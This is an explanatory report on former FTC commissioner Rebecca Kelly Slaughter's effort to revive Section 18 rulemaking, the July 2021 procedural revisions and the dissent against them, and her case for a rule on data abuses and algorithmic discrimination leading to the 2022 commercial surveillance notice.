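# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's push for FTC rulemaking on data and algorithms

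## How the FTC makes rules, and the group Slaughter created in March 2021

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers and polices competition across most of the economy. It mostly does this by bringing cases against individual companies, but it can also write rules that bind a whole industry. In March 2021 Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, created a group of lawyers to revive its rule-writing. She wanted the FTC to use its power under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which it had hardly used to make new rules since the 1980s. One of her main goals was to curb what she called data abuses, the harms that come from collecting data about people and using it to target them or make decisions about them.

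The FTC has five commissioners when every seat is full. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to Mayer Brown's *Changes in the Makeup of the FTC May Impact Antitrust Policy* (2025). The president also chooses the chair. Slaughter, a Democrat and former chief counsel to Senator Charles Schumer, joined in May 2018 and was acting chair from January to June 2021, according to a career sketch in the National Funeral Directors Association's *FTC Confirms Appointments of Two Commissioners* (2024). She stayed on as a commissioner when Lina Khan became chair. President Trump removed her in March 2025, and the Supreme Court allowed the removal 6–3 on June 29, 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026).

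### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws unfair methods of competition (the FTC's share of antitrust law) and unfair or deceptive acts or practices (its consumer-protection role). Section 18 concerns unfair or deceptive practices.

The Act does not define deception, but the FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Congress did write a test for unfairness. According to the plain-language summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

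A retailer that keeps customers' card numbers on an unprotected server may never have promised anything about security, so deception would be hard to prove. But an FTC lawyer would have a decent argument that the practice is unfair, because shoppers could lose real money, they can't inspect the server, and the little the retailer saves doesn't make up for the loss.

### A Section 18 rulemaking, step by step

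Most federal agencies make rules by notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The agency publishes a proposed rule, the public comments on it, and the agency weighs the comments before issuing a final rule. The FTC can use this simpler procedure for consumer protection only where Congress has authorized it for a particular subject. These subjects include children's online privacy, contact lens prescriptions, "Made in USA" labels and auto dealers, according to *Keynote Remarks of FTC Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (Slaughter, 2021), a May 4 speech to the Consumer Federation of America.

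For any other unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC must use Section 18 to issue a trade regulation rule. Lawyers call this process Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, after the 1975 Act that created it. Slaughter described it as everything the APA requires plus some additions. Those additions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, are substantial.

Before it proposes a rule, the FTC must publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR). The notice describes the area of inquiry, the FTC's objectives and the regulatory alternatives it is considering, and invites responses. The FTC must also send the notice to its Senate and House oversight committees. Under the APA, such a notice is optional.

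Next, the FTC issues a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM), which contains the exact text of the rule, any alternatives and the reasons for the proposal. It must send the notice to the two committees 30 days before publication. The FTC may issue an NPRM only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, based on either earlier cease-and-desist orders against the practice or other information that indicates a widespread pattern. A separate section of the Act requires the FTC to prepare a preliminary analysis of the expected benefits and costs of the proposal and the alternatives.

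The process also includes an informal hearing, which ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking lacks, where any interested person may present a position orally. The presiding officer makes a recommended decision and reports to a chief presiding officer, who must not report to anyone else on the Commission's staff. If the Commission finds a disputed issue of material fact that it needs to resolve, participants may submit rebuttals and cross-examine people who have testified. Slaughter's examples of such disputes were whether a claim misleads consumers and whether competent evidence supports it. The Commission decides how much cross-examination is needed for a full disclosure of the facts. It can also set time limits on oral presentations, ask the questions itself on a participant's behalf, and restrict how many people represent the same interest.

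The FTC must base the final rule on the record of these proceedings and publish a statement of basis and purpose with it. The statement must cover how prevalent the practice is, how and in what context it is unfair or deceptive, and the rule's economic effect, including on small businesses and consumers.

Opponents then have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal court of appeals. The court must set the rule aside if substantial evidence in the record as a whole does not support it, or if limits on cross-examination or rebuttal prevented the disclosure of disputed facts that the Commission needed for a fair decision. For an ordinary APA rule, courts ask only whether the agency was arbitrary or capricious. American Action Forum's *Primer*, a critical account of the FTC from a center-right think tank, calls that standard more agency-friendly.

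To repeal a trade regulation rule or make substantive changes to it, the FTC must follow the same procedure it uses to issue one. A rule that survives court challenges is therefore hard for a later majority to undo, which is part of the appeal for anyone who wants a lasting policy.

### From the 1975 Act to 2021

Section 18 dates from the Magnuson-Moss Warranty—Federal Trade Commission Improvement Act of 1975. The FTC soon opened proceedings on one industry after another. The Eyeglass Rule of 1978 required eye doctors to give patients their prescriptions so they could buy glasses elsewhere. Two more rules followed in 1984 after years of work. The Funeral Rule requires funeral homes to give customers an itemized price list, and the Credit Practices Rule bans some harsh terms in consumer loans.

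The most criticized proposal concerned television advertising to young children. In 1978 the FTC began to consider restrictions, including an outright ban, and critics mocked the agency as a national nanny. Congress responded with the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980, which barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising in that proceeding or a substantially similar one. The bar is still part of Section 18. The 1980 Act also added much of the procedure above, including the ANPR, the notices to Congress and the regulatory analysis. Congress added the prevalence requirement in 1994, when it also wrote the unfairness test into Section 5.

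The American Action Forum argues that the Section 18 rulemaking process has worked as Congress intended, because it pushed the FTC away from sweeping regulation and toward specific cases. Slaughter agreed on the facts but thought the agency was neglecting a powerful tool. By her account, the FTC had updated some of its Section 18 rules but had not completed a new one since the 1980s, and the later rules of the first wave had each taken more than eight years.

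Companies instead had to learn from the FTC's lawsuits and settlements what it expected of them. Some fought the agency in court, and Wiley's *FTC Prepares to Expand Rulemaking, Including on Privacy and Data Use* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, cites the long data security cases involving the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD.

### Penalties and refunds

Much of Slaughter's case for rules in 2021 was about civil penalties. If a company commits an unfair or deceptive practice that no rule covers, she said, the FTC can only order it to stop. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the company later violates that order. There is a narrow exception for companies that knowingly do what the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against someone else. With a rule in place, the FTC can seek penalties for a first violation if the company knew, or plainly should have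 known, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

The maximum penalty in 2021 was $43,792 per violation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $43,792*. If a company knowingly broke a rule in its dealings with 1,000 customers, and a court counted each customer as one violation, the maximum would be about $43.8 million. Without a rule, the same conduct would normally bring no penalty the first time. Actual penalties tend to be far below the maximum, since courts must consider factors such as a company's ability to pay, but even a small fraction of $43.8 million would be more serious than an order to stop.

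The maximum is now $53,088 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025), which would bring the example to about $53.1 million. It normally rises with inflation every year but has not changed since January 2025. In the memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), White House budget director Vought told agencies to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had left them without the October 2025 price data that the formula needs.

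The more urgent problem was getting refunds for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to ask a federal court for an injunction. For about forty years, with the approval of eight federal appeals courts, the FTC had also used it to make companies give up ill-gotten gains and repay their customers. On April 22, 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize this kind of monetary relief.

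The FTC could still use Section 19, which covers civil actions for violations of rules and cease-and-desist orders (U.S. Code, 2015). If no rule applies, this route is slow because the agency must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If a company has broken a trade regulation rule, the FTC can go straight to court for refunds. *AMG* therefore made rules considerably more valuable to the agency than they had been a month earlier.

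### The rulemaking group

Slaughter announced the group on March 25, 2021, before the decision, and the FTC cited the risk of losing Section 13(b) as a reason for creating it. Until then, individual bureaus and divisions had each looked after their own rules, and most of the work was periodic review of existing ones. The General Counsel's office already had some part in rulemaking. The FTC's *Office of the General Counsel Organizational Chart* (2013) shows one assistant general counsel for "Policy & Rulemaking." Slaughter added a team in that office to plan and carry out rulemaking for the whole agency, with an emphasis on new rules.

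The group covered competition as well as consumer protection. Slaughter said it was time to "activate" the FTC's authority to make rules on unfair methods of competition, though some lawyers dispute that the FTC has this authority. The FTC later used it to ban non-compete clauses in employment contracts, but has since removed the ban from the federal rulebook. On the consumer side, she wanted rules that would deter both "the novel harms of the digital economy and persistent old scams alike." She also thought clear rules would help honest businesses know where the limits were. In the May speech, she said it made sense to have one group that understood all of the FTC's rulemaking powers, because they are so technical and so different from one another. She also said in that speech that algorithms were supercharging unfair and deceptive practices.

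Within six weeks, Slaughter picked Austin King to lead the group as Associate General Counsel for Rulemaking. King had advised her on consumer protection since 2018 and came to the FTC from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the FTC's *Names Austin King Associate General Counsel for New Rulemaking Group*.

It is unclear how many people King had, but there cannot have been many. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) lists 50 full-time positions for the entire General Counsel's office, out of 1,140 at the agency. Those 50 people also defended the FTC in court, advised the commissioners, ran the ethics program and answered freedom-of-information requests. In a May 2021 letter on the FTC's budget, Consumer Reports (2021) noted that the agency had received no additional funds for the group's work and would have to take staff from other priorities.

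It is also unclear whether the group still exists. An undated chart, FTC's *Office of the General Counsel*, has posts for litigation, legal counsel, opinions, ethics and energy, but none for rulemaking, so King's old post seems to be gone. The chart names Lucas Croslow as general counsel, which dates it after February 10, 2025, when the agency's new chairman announced his choice for the job, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Names General Counsel and Heads of Consumer Protection and Competition Bureaus*. The FTC may have dissolved the group or moved its lawyers to another team, but there is no clear public record of either.

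### First reactions

Consumer advocates welcomed the group, and most named issues they wanted it to address. Amina Abdu, in the Consumer Federation of America's *FTC's New Rulemaking Group Will Strengthen Desperately Needed Rules* (2021), hoped that rules would promote competition more efficiently than enforcement alone, especially in fast-moving digital markets. Consumer Reports wanted action on dominant online platforms, hidden hotel and ticket fees, and auto dealers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in *FTC Announces New Rulemaking Group* (2021), pointed to its 2020 petition for a rule on commercial uses of artificial intelligence.

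Business lawyers mostly expected a privacy rule. WilmerHale's *FTC Set To Flex Its Rulemaking Authority* (2021) called the group a likely first step toward a comprehensive privacy rule. It said the FTC would probably see little downside in starting, because the effort might push Congress to pass a privacy law and, if it didn't, would still bring the FTC closer to the enforcement power it wanted. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Lays Groundwork for Rulemakings* focused more on competition. It said competition law might move from case-by-case decisions toward a European-style regulatory regime, with lawsuits over the FTC's authority along the way.

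Wiley's lawyers noted that the FTC had comparatively little experience of ordinary rulemaking. They also noted that the group gave the chair more control over the work, because the chair appoints the general counsel, but that every notice and final rule would still need a Commission vote. In March 2021 the Commission had four members, two from each party, so Slaughter could set up the group on her own but could not issue a rule without a Republican vote.

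Slaughter could not change the statute either, but she argued in May that many of the burdens people associated with Section 18 came from the FTC's own Rules of Practice, which the Commission could rewrite without Congress. By July the Commission had a Democratic majority, and it rewrote those rules in *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021).

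## The July 2021 changes to rulemaking procedure and the Republican dissent

On July 1, 2021, at Khan's first open meeting as chair, the Commission voted 3–2 to rewrite its procedures for Section 18 rules. Democrats Khan, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra voted for the change, and Republicans Christine Wilson and Noah Phillips voted against it. The commissioners had voted in private for decades, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that welcomed both the new openness and the new procedures.

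The commission met on one week's notice and every vote followed party lines, according to *Chopra, Khan, Slaughter Take Control of the Federal Trade Commission* (MacLeod, 2021), a critical account published the next day by a lawyer for businesses. Wilson moved to seek public comment on the procedural changes before adopting them. Phillips moved to keep an administrative law judge in charge of hearings and to keep the published staff report. Both motions failed. Phillips also complained that the public could speak only after the commissioners had voted.

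Slaughter wrote the majority's statement, which Khan and Chopra joined. In the FTC's press release, she said the Commission could now issue timely rules on problems "ranging from data abuses to dark patterns" (designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make). On July 9 the majority reissued her text, almost word for word, as the FTC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Adoption of Revised Section 18 Rulemaking* (2021). The new label had some legal weight because a Commission statement binds the agency until a later vote replaces it, as Wilson and Phillips pointed out the same day in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* (2021). Their joint dissent was much blunter than the one Wilson had issued alone on July 1, which consisted mostly of questions to her colleagues.

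The changes took effect on July 22, the day they appeared in the Federal Register. The FTC did not have to ask for public comment, because the APA exempts rules about an agency's own organization and procedure. Under the same exemption, a later majority could undo the changes with a single vote, which it could not do with a trade regulation rule.

### What changed

Most of the changes concern the informal hearing and the steps after it. LegalFix's *§ 1.13* reproduces the former hearing rule, which is the main source for the old procedures described below.

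| | Before July 22, 2021 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chief presiding officer | Chief administrative law judge | The chair, or someone the chair chooses |
| Final list of disputed issues | Presiding officer, after public comment | Commission, in the first hearing notice |
| Speakers and cross-examiners | Presiding officer | Commission, before the hearing |
| Length of hearing | Presiding officer set the schedule | Five days within a 30-day period, unless the Commission extends it |
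| Unwilling witnesses and documents | Participants could ask for a compulsory demand | No such procedure |
| Appeals against the presiding officer's rulings | During the proceeding, in limited cases | After the hearing |
| Staff report on the evidence | Required | Not required |
| Public comment after the hearing | At least 60 days | None required |

Under the new procedures, the Commission first lists any disputed issues of material fact in the NPRM. People who want to speak at a hearing must ask before the comment period closes, and they can propose more disputed issues at the same time. Before a hearing, the Commission publishes a first notice with the date, the presiding officer, the speakers and its final list of issues. People can then ask to cross-examine speakers or submit rebuttals, and the Commission names those it will allow to do so in a second notice.

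Anyone who wants to cross-examine has to give a specific justification. The request is stronger if it concerns a specific fact rather than a "legislative" one, meaning a general fact of the kind lawmakers weigh when setting policy. For example, the questions a company asked in a survey would be a specific fact, while how shoppers in general respond to fine print would probably be a legislative one. The old rules already made this distinction, but they also let the Commission or the presiding officer open other issues to cross-examination. The new rules limit it to disputed issues of material fact.

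The presiding officer can still add or change disputed issues at any time, with or without a participant's request, and can decide who may cross-examine on a new issue. A participant who requests a change must show good cause for not having raised the issue earlier. Wilson and Phillips did not mention this power, which means the Commission's "final" list of issues can still change.

The officer now has 60 days after the hearing to make a recommended decision. The old rule set no deadline. Unless someone extends the hearing or appeals a ruling, the recommendation is due within about three months of the hearing's start. It is also narrower than before, since it may only explain how the officer would resolve the disputed facts. That limit is slightly at odds with Section 18, which calls for a recommended decision based on all relevant and material evidence. The new rule repeats that phrase before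 adding the limit.

The loss of compulsory powers was limited because the presiding officer could never compel anyone alone. Under the old rule, a participant or the FTC's staff could ask the officer to compel someone to appear, hand over documents or answer written questions. If the officer agreed, the Commission still decided whether to issue a demand. Still, a company or consumer group that wants evidence from an unwilling source no longer has a formal way to ask for it. The FTC called the procedure unnecessary and inconsistent with an informal hearing.

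Appeals also became simpler. Previously, a participant could ask the presiding officer to send an important ruling to the Commission during the proceeding, and could petition the Commission directly about the list of issues. Now a participant has ten days after the hearing to challenge a ruling that denied or limited cross-examination or rebuttal. The petition must show that the ruling kept out a disputed fact that the Commission needed for a fair decision. A court of appeals would later apply nearly the same test, so the petition lets the Commission correct a serious mistake before a court finds it.

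The majority said its rules on private contacts with commissioners would increase transparency. After the FTC proposes a rule, a commissioner's adviser must file a transcript or summary of any conversation with an outsider about the proposal's merits. A summary must name everyone who took part and cover the data and arguments they presented. Part of this dated from 1980, when Congress told the FTC to announce such meetings in its weekly calendar and keep a record or summary of them, under a provision now in the U.S. Code.

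The majority also slightly overstated what the new rule does. In its statement, it promised that both written and oral communications would go into the rulemaking record. But under the rule, a letter that arrives outside a comment period goes into a separate public record unless the Commission votes to move it, so it isn't automatically part of the evidence for a rulemaking.

The changes kept every step that the FTC Act requires, including the ANPR, the notices to Congress, the analysis of benefits and costs, and the right to a hearing. The Commission can announce different procedures at the start of a particular rulemaking, so a future majority that wanted a staff report could restore it for one rule without changing the Rules of Practice.

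### Who runs the hearing

Wilson and Phillips thought the worst change was to let the chair choose who runs the hearing. The chief presiding officer appoints the presiding officer, who rules on disputes and recommends findings to the Commission. Because the chief judge no longer held the first role, they argued, a chair could pick someone who would produce the record the majority wanted. They said critics in the 1970s had commonly suspected this and saw the presiding officer as a puppet of the agency's management. Their evidence was 1979 testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several trade groups. That testimony shows that affected businesses distrusted the hearings, but they also had an interest in stopping the rules.

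The majority answered that the judge's role had contributed to a "myth" that Section 18 required something like an endless trial. In its view, the change gave the Commission more control over its rulemaking and made it more accountable for the result.

The wording of Section 18 favors the majority. It puts the presiding officer under a chief, and that chief may not answer to another "officer or employee" of the FTC. The chair meets that condition because no one at the agency supervises the chair. The chair must follow the Commission's general policies, but the Commission as a body is not an officer or employee. Another commissioner would qualify for the same reason. The new rule repeats the statutory condition for anyone else the chair appoints, so a staff lawyer with a supervisor would not qualify. A harder case would be an appointee who formally met the condition but took instructions from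 the chair in practice, which would arguably violate it.

Wilson and Phillips complained that the change defeated the purpose of the law, though they did not claim that it broke the law. They had a decent point. The statute protects the chief presiding officer from pressure by others at the agency, which does little if that officer is the person who most wants the rule. A chair who had campaigned for a rule, put it on the agenda and voted to propose it could also choose who decides how much opponents may question the evidence.

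The rules limit what a chair could do with this power. The presiding officer may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact, presumably including the chair, and the hearing has a public transcript. The officer's recommendation doesn't bind the Commission, so an officer friendly to the chair would matter mainly through rulings on what enters the record. The old system was also less independent than the dissent implied, because the former rule allowed the Commission or its members to preside.

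### Who decides which facts are in dispute

Wilson and Phillips also feared that the new system would let a majority of commissioners keep inconvenient questions out of the hearing and so control which facts reached the record. If the Commission leaves an issue off its list, opponents may be able to comment on it but not to question the people who testified about it. Under the old system, the presiding officer settled the list after the public had commented at length.

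The majority said it made the change to speed up rulemaking, because naming the issues in the NPRM would stop unrelated matters from holding up a proceeding late in the process. It could also point to the statute, which allows cross-examination "if the Commission determines" that there are disputed issues to resolve. The Commission may delegate that decision to a presiding officer, as it used to, but does not have to.

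The fear about the record seems overstated. Anyone can still file data and arguments on any issue of fact, law or policy, and those comments become part of the record whether or not the Commission lists the issue. But opponents could lose the chance to test the other side's evidence by questioning a witness, which is a serious loss if a rule depends on, say, one expert's estimate of how many consumers a practice harms.

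### Public input

Under the old procedures, the FTC's staff had to publish a report that analyzed the evidence and recommended the form of the final rule. The presiding officer then made a recommended decision, and the public had at least 60 days to comment on both. Wilson and Phillips valued this stage because a final rule can differ from the proposal, and outsiders who see it taking shape can spot side effects that the agency has missed. Wilson was particularly concerned about small businesses and marginalized communities.

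They also argued that the staff report added little time, since the staff would have to write a final recommendation to the commissioners anyway. That seems a little optimistic, because a document that outsiders will criticize probably takes more care than an internal memo, and the 60-day comment period added to the delay.

The majority said, correctly, that Congress had never required these steps and that the public would still have far more opportunity to take part than under the APA. But opponents of a rule had even more opportunity before July 2021, and the majority did not explain why it put so little value on public comment on a nearly finished rule. Wilson conceded on July 1 that the shorter process "may comply with the statute as drafted," but she preferred the longer one because it gave the public more say.

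Adopting the changes without public comment did not help the majority's case. The APA did not require comment, but the Commission could have taken a month or two to seek it. The majority may have had a political reason to hurry. MacLeod noted that Chopra had been nominated to lead the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and that his departure would end the Democrats' majority.

### The risk in court

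Wilson and Phillips predicted that the new procedures would make rules easier to challenge. They argued that if the Commission drew up a narrow list of issues, a court could find that the agency had cut off necessary cross-examination, and the FTC would have to start again after years of work. According to MacLeod, they also said at the July 1 meeting that removing the judge would help challengers portray FTC rules as politically motivated.

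The majority did not respond to this directly, except to claim that the new procedures followed the statute closely. The risk was real, but it depended on how the Commission used its discretion. A cautious majority could list every plausible dispute and allow plenty of questions, which would leave it in about the same position as before. The first major defeats involved two other procedural steps, both of which the 2021 revisions had kept. One federal appeals court threw out a rule because the FTC had not issued a preliminary regulatory analysis, and another faulted a rule that lacked an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026).

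### Why Section 18 fell out of use

These arguments reflected a disagreement about history. The majority said that the 1980 Act had made some lasting revisions "around the edges," but that the FTC itself had done the real damage. In the majority's account, the agency's leaders in the 1980s wanted fewer rules and used the Rules of Practice to slow rulemaking. Commentators and policymakers then came to believe that Section 18 was too difficult to use, though the FTC had created much of the difficulty. On this view, the FTC could fix much of the problem without Congress.

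Wilson and Phillips said this had the history backward. They cited a 1979 study by Barry Boyer for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that examines how agencies work. Boyer found that many in Congress wanted to control the FTC's broad discretion when they passed the 1975 Act, and that they did so mostly through procedure, leaving the power itself broad. If that is right, the procedures were the main check on the agency, and it could not treat them as red tape.

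The dissenters also thought the 1980 Act made substantial changes. Besides requiring the ANPR and the regulatory analysis, it restricted the FTC's work on children's advertising, funeral homes and voluntary industry standards. It also required regular oversight hearings and gave Congress a veto over FTC rules, though the courts later held the veto unconstitutional. Wilson recalled at the meeting that Congress had temporarily cut off the agency's funding and forced it to shut down. She thought the FTC had added the extra steps to its Rules of Practice to respect the spirit of what Congress wanted and to win back public trust. She warned that Congress was again considering bills to take away some of the agency's authority.

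Both sides accepted that the FTC had added steps the statute did not require. They disagreed about why it had done so and how much those steps mattered.

Neither side offered much evidence on the second question. Slaughter had said in May that the later rules of the first wave each took more than eight years, but the majority did not show how much of that time went to staff reports, hearings or post-hearing comment, and the dissenters did not show how much came from the steps Congress required. The FTC finished both the Funeral Rule and the Credit Practices Rule after the 1980 Act, so the Act did not make new rules impossible. The majority's own account suggests another explanation, that the FTC's leaders after 1980 mostly did not want new rules and so would have issued few under any procedure.

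That explanation seems at least as plausible as the other two, and it makes the 2021 changes look less important as a remedy. They could save months at the end of a rulemaking, perhaps more if a hearing was heavily contested, but they did not reduce the work of showing that a practice is widespread or analyzing a rule's costs. The majority seems to have understood that part of the value was symbolic, since it said it wanted to "signal a change in Commission practice and ambition."

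### The procedures in 2026

The 2021 procedures appear to still be in force. CustomsMobile's *Title 16*, a copy of the regulations checked in February 2026, has the 2021 text with only small later edits. An October 2021 amendment changed how the FTC handles petitions, and the FTC described its 2023 edits to this part as fixes to misspellings, cross-references and the like. Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 1* had the same section headings in August 2026, and in a September copy from Lexaris, the chair still serves as chief presiding officer or chooses someone else. The FTC issued another "Rules of Practice" notice in 2026, but it concerned clearance for former employees, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FTC Scraps Non-Compete Ban*.

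A chair chosen by President Trump now has the power that Wilson and Phillips did not want Khan to have. That chair could use it to run hearings on new rules or on the repeal of old ones, because Section 18 requires the same procedure for both.

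## The case for a rule on data and algorithmic harms, and the objections to it

Slaughter began asking for a data rule almost two years before the FTC changed its procedures. In a September 2019 speech at the University of Colorado, *The Near Future of U.S. Privacy Law* (Slaughter, 2019), she said the agency should worry about "data abuses," not only about privacy. Privacy usually means limits on collecting or sharing information people want to keep to themselves. Slaughter thought this was too narrow, because companies also use data to decide what people see and can get.

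Her example was a free jigsaw app she had downloaded for her seven-year-old son. He had to watch short videos to earn coins for new puzzles, and her husband overheard one that attacked women for working outside the home. The family switched to a paid app without ads, but she pointed out that not everyone can afford one.

She also wanted to move beyond notice and consent, the idea that a company may use people's data as it likes if it tells them and they agree. She cited an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 76 working days. Even someone who read them all could only accept each company's terms or go without its service.

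Slaughter acknowledged that a Section 18 rulemaking might take years and use staff time that would otherwise go to enforcement. But she thought the evidence it produced would help Congress even if Congress later wrote its own law. In her view, the worst outcome would be for years to pass without a law and for the FTC to still not have started a rulemaking.

### Six kinds of algorithmic harm

By January 2020 she was concentrating on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. She gave a speech on them at UCLA, *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, 2020), and expanded it into a paper of the same title with two members of her staff. The paper, by Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021), came out a month after the procedural changes. They divided the harms into six kinds:

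- Faulty inputs: an algorithm learns from skewed data, as when Amazon trained a hiring tool on résumés that came mostly from men and it discriminated against women.
- Faulty conclusions: a product claims to infer things that its data cannot support, such as the more than 60 personality traits that one company said it could read from a 30-second video.
- Failure to test: a company does not check how its algorithm treats different groups, which allowed a widely used health care tool to favor white patients.
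- Proxy discrimination: neutral data stands in for race or sex, as when Facebook allegedly used people's "likes" and locations to choose who saw housing ads.
- Surveillance capitalism: companies collect data to capture people's attention and sell it, and YouTube's recommendations could lead toddlers from harmless videos to disturbing ones.
- Threats to competition: pricing algorithms may help sellers collude, and a dominant company's store of data may keep rivals out.

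The health care tool is the best of these examples. It was meant to find chronically ill patients who needed extra care, and it used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But white patients spend more on health care than equally sick Black patients, so the tool underestimated how sick Black patients were. Researchers compared about 6,000 Black and 40,000 white patients at one hospital and found that Black patients had more chronic diseases than white patients with the same risk score. They estimated that the flaw cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with them and reduced the bias by 84%.

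Comparing the scores with how sick the patients were revealed the problem, without any need to prove bad intent or understand every detail of the software. The manufacturer could have made the same comparison years earlier. This is a strong argument for testing, though an FTC rule would not cover every hospital that uses such a tool, because the FTC Act generally exempts nonprofits.

Some of the other evidence was weaker. Amazon abandoned its hiring tool before deploying it. The job site ZipRecruiter raised its profits by setting a different price for each customer, but Slaughter and her colleagues acknowledged that most customers paid less than before. In the UCLA speech, Slaughter also mentioned a man whose Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator later investigated the card and found no unlawful discrimination, and the example does not appear in the 2021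 paper.

### Why she wanted a rule

Slaughter's main complaint about enforcement was that it usually comes after the harm. Even algorithmic disgorgement, the remedy she found most promising, has this weakness. It is an order that makes a company delete data it collected illegally and any algorithms it built with that data. The FTC obtained such an order in January 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app company that had allegedly broken its promises about facial recognition. These orders may deter other companies, but they can't undo earlier harms, such as a job applicant's rejection.

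Algorithms also make violations hard to find. Lenders must send a notice to anyone they turn down, but the notice covers only that person's application, so it can't reveal a pattern. Civil rights laws already ban discrimination in credit, housing and employment, but an opaque system makes discrimination harder to prove. Slaughter also wanted a rule because it would make civil penalties possible.

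Slaughter never published the text of a rule, but she wanted one that would require transparency, fairness and accountability. Companies would have to make automated decisions as explainable as possible, and outsiders would be able to test the results. The rule would limit or prohibit discriminatory uses. Companies would also have to do regular audits and impact assessments and offer redress to people harmed by wrong or unfair decisions. She said the requirements should depend on the context and the risk, and asked technologists, lawyers and advocates to help write them.

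Slaughter conceded that a rule could prohibit only what the FTC could already challenge under Section 5. It could only give companies advance notice of what was prohibited. She also called Section 18 "slow and imperfect" and the unfairness test an imperfect tool for dealing with discrimination.

### How a testing rule would fare

An FTC rule could require companies to test hiring and credit algorithms for accuracy and bias before using them. Such a rule would cover most private employers, companies that sell hiring software, and online lenders that are not banks. It would not cover banks, because the FTC Act exempts them.

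The FTC would first need reason to believe that the use of untested algorithms was both unfair and widespread. It would have few past orders to rely on. Its cases against tenant-screening companies, for example, concerned the accuracy of background reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It could look for evidence elsewhere, but companies rarely publish what they test. Its best option would probably be to use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions about their practices. A 6(b) study of 30 or 40 software vendors and lenders would be far more persuasive than news stories.

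A trade regulation rule must also define the illegal practice "with specificity," though it can add requirements to prevent that practice. In 1979 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC rule on vocational schools partly because the agency had listed requirements without properly defining what was unfair. A rule requiring companies to "ensure fairness" would be open to the same challenge, because fairness has several definitions that can conflict. If 60% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 40% in another would, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would still approve the groups at different rates. The FTC would be safer specifying what companies must measure, how often, and what records they must keep.

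The rule's strongest point under the unfairness test is that people can't avoid the injury. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm is evaluating them, and they can't inspect it if they do. Losing a job or a loan is clearly a substantial injury, but failing to test an algorithm doesn't always cause one, because an untested algorithm might work well. The FTC would have to show that skipping the testing was likely to cause harm.

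The hardest part would be weighing the harm against the benefits. One study that Slaughter and colleagues cited found that face-to-face lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 0.079 percentage points more interest on home-purchase loans, while algorithmic lenders charged them 0.053 points more. On a $300,000 mortgage, the extra interest is about $240 a year with a face-to-face lender and $160 with an algorithm. The algorithms still discriminated, but a rule that drove lenders back to human judgment could make borrowers worse off. A testing rule is less open to this objection, since it leaves the algorithms in use and helps companies fix them. The FTC would still have to show that the improvement was worth the cost, especially for small companies.

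A rule would also pose a practical problem for lenders, who may lack the data to test for bias because federal rules generally stop them from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending. An exception lets lenders ask in order to test themselves, but Slaughter said very few use it. Lenders may fear that the results would help someone sue them. A good rule would have to address that fear, perhaps by being more lenient with companies that test and fix their algorithms, as Slaughter wanted enforcers to be.

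A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The FTC could prohibit companies from advertising a hiring or credit algorithm as accurate or unbiased unless they had tested it. This rule would rest on the FTC's authority over deceptive practices, under which it has long required evidence for advertising claims. But it would not cover companies that made no such claims.

### The August 2022 notice

The FTC eventually chose a much larger project. On August 11, 2022, it voted 3–2 to issue the ANPR, published as *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had taken Chopra's seat, voted for it, and Wilson and Phillips voted against it.

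The notice contained 95 questions, on subjects from children's screen time to biometric data, according to *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking* (2022), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. On automated decisions, the FTC asked how common algorithmic errors were and whether companies should have to certify that their systems met accuracy standards. It also asked how to measure discrimination, whether to restrict systems that produced it, and whether the agency's unfairness power covered it.

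The FTC cited Slaughter's paper for the point that an algorithm can produce unequal results even if it uses no protected trait. The agency also suggested that consumer consent "may be irrelevant" given the scale of data collection, going somewhat further than her 2019 speech. In her supporting statement, Slaughter backed both the rulemaking and a privacy law from Congress.

The evidence of discrimination was still thin. The FTC said employers' systems had reportedly learned to prefer men, but its main source was the story about Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. Its lending example was still under investigation. Its best example was Meta, which had just settled a Justice Department case over housing ads. The FTC said only that harmful practices "may be prevalent," and it would have needed much more evidence to propose a rule.

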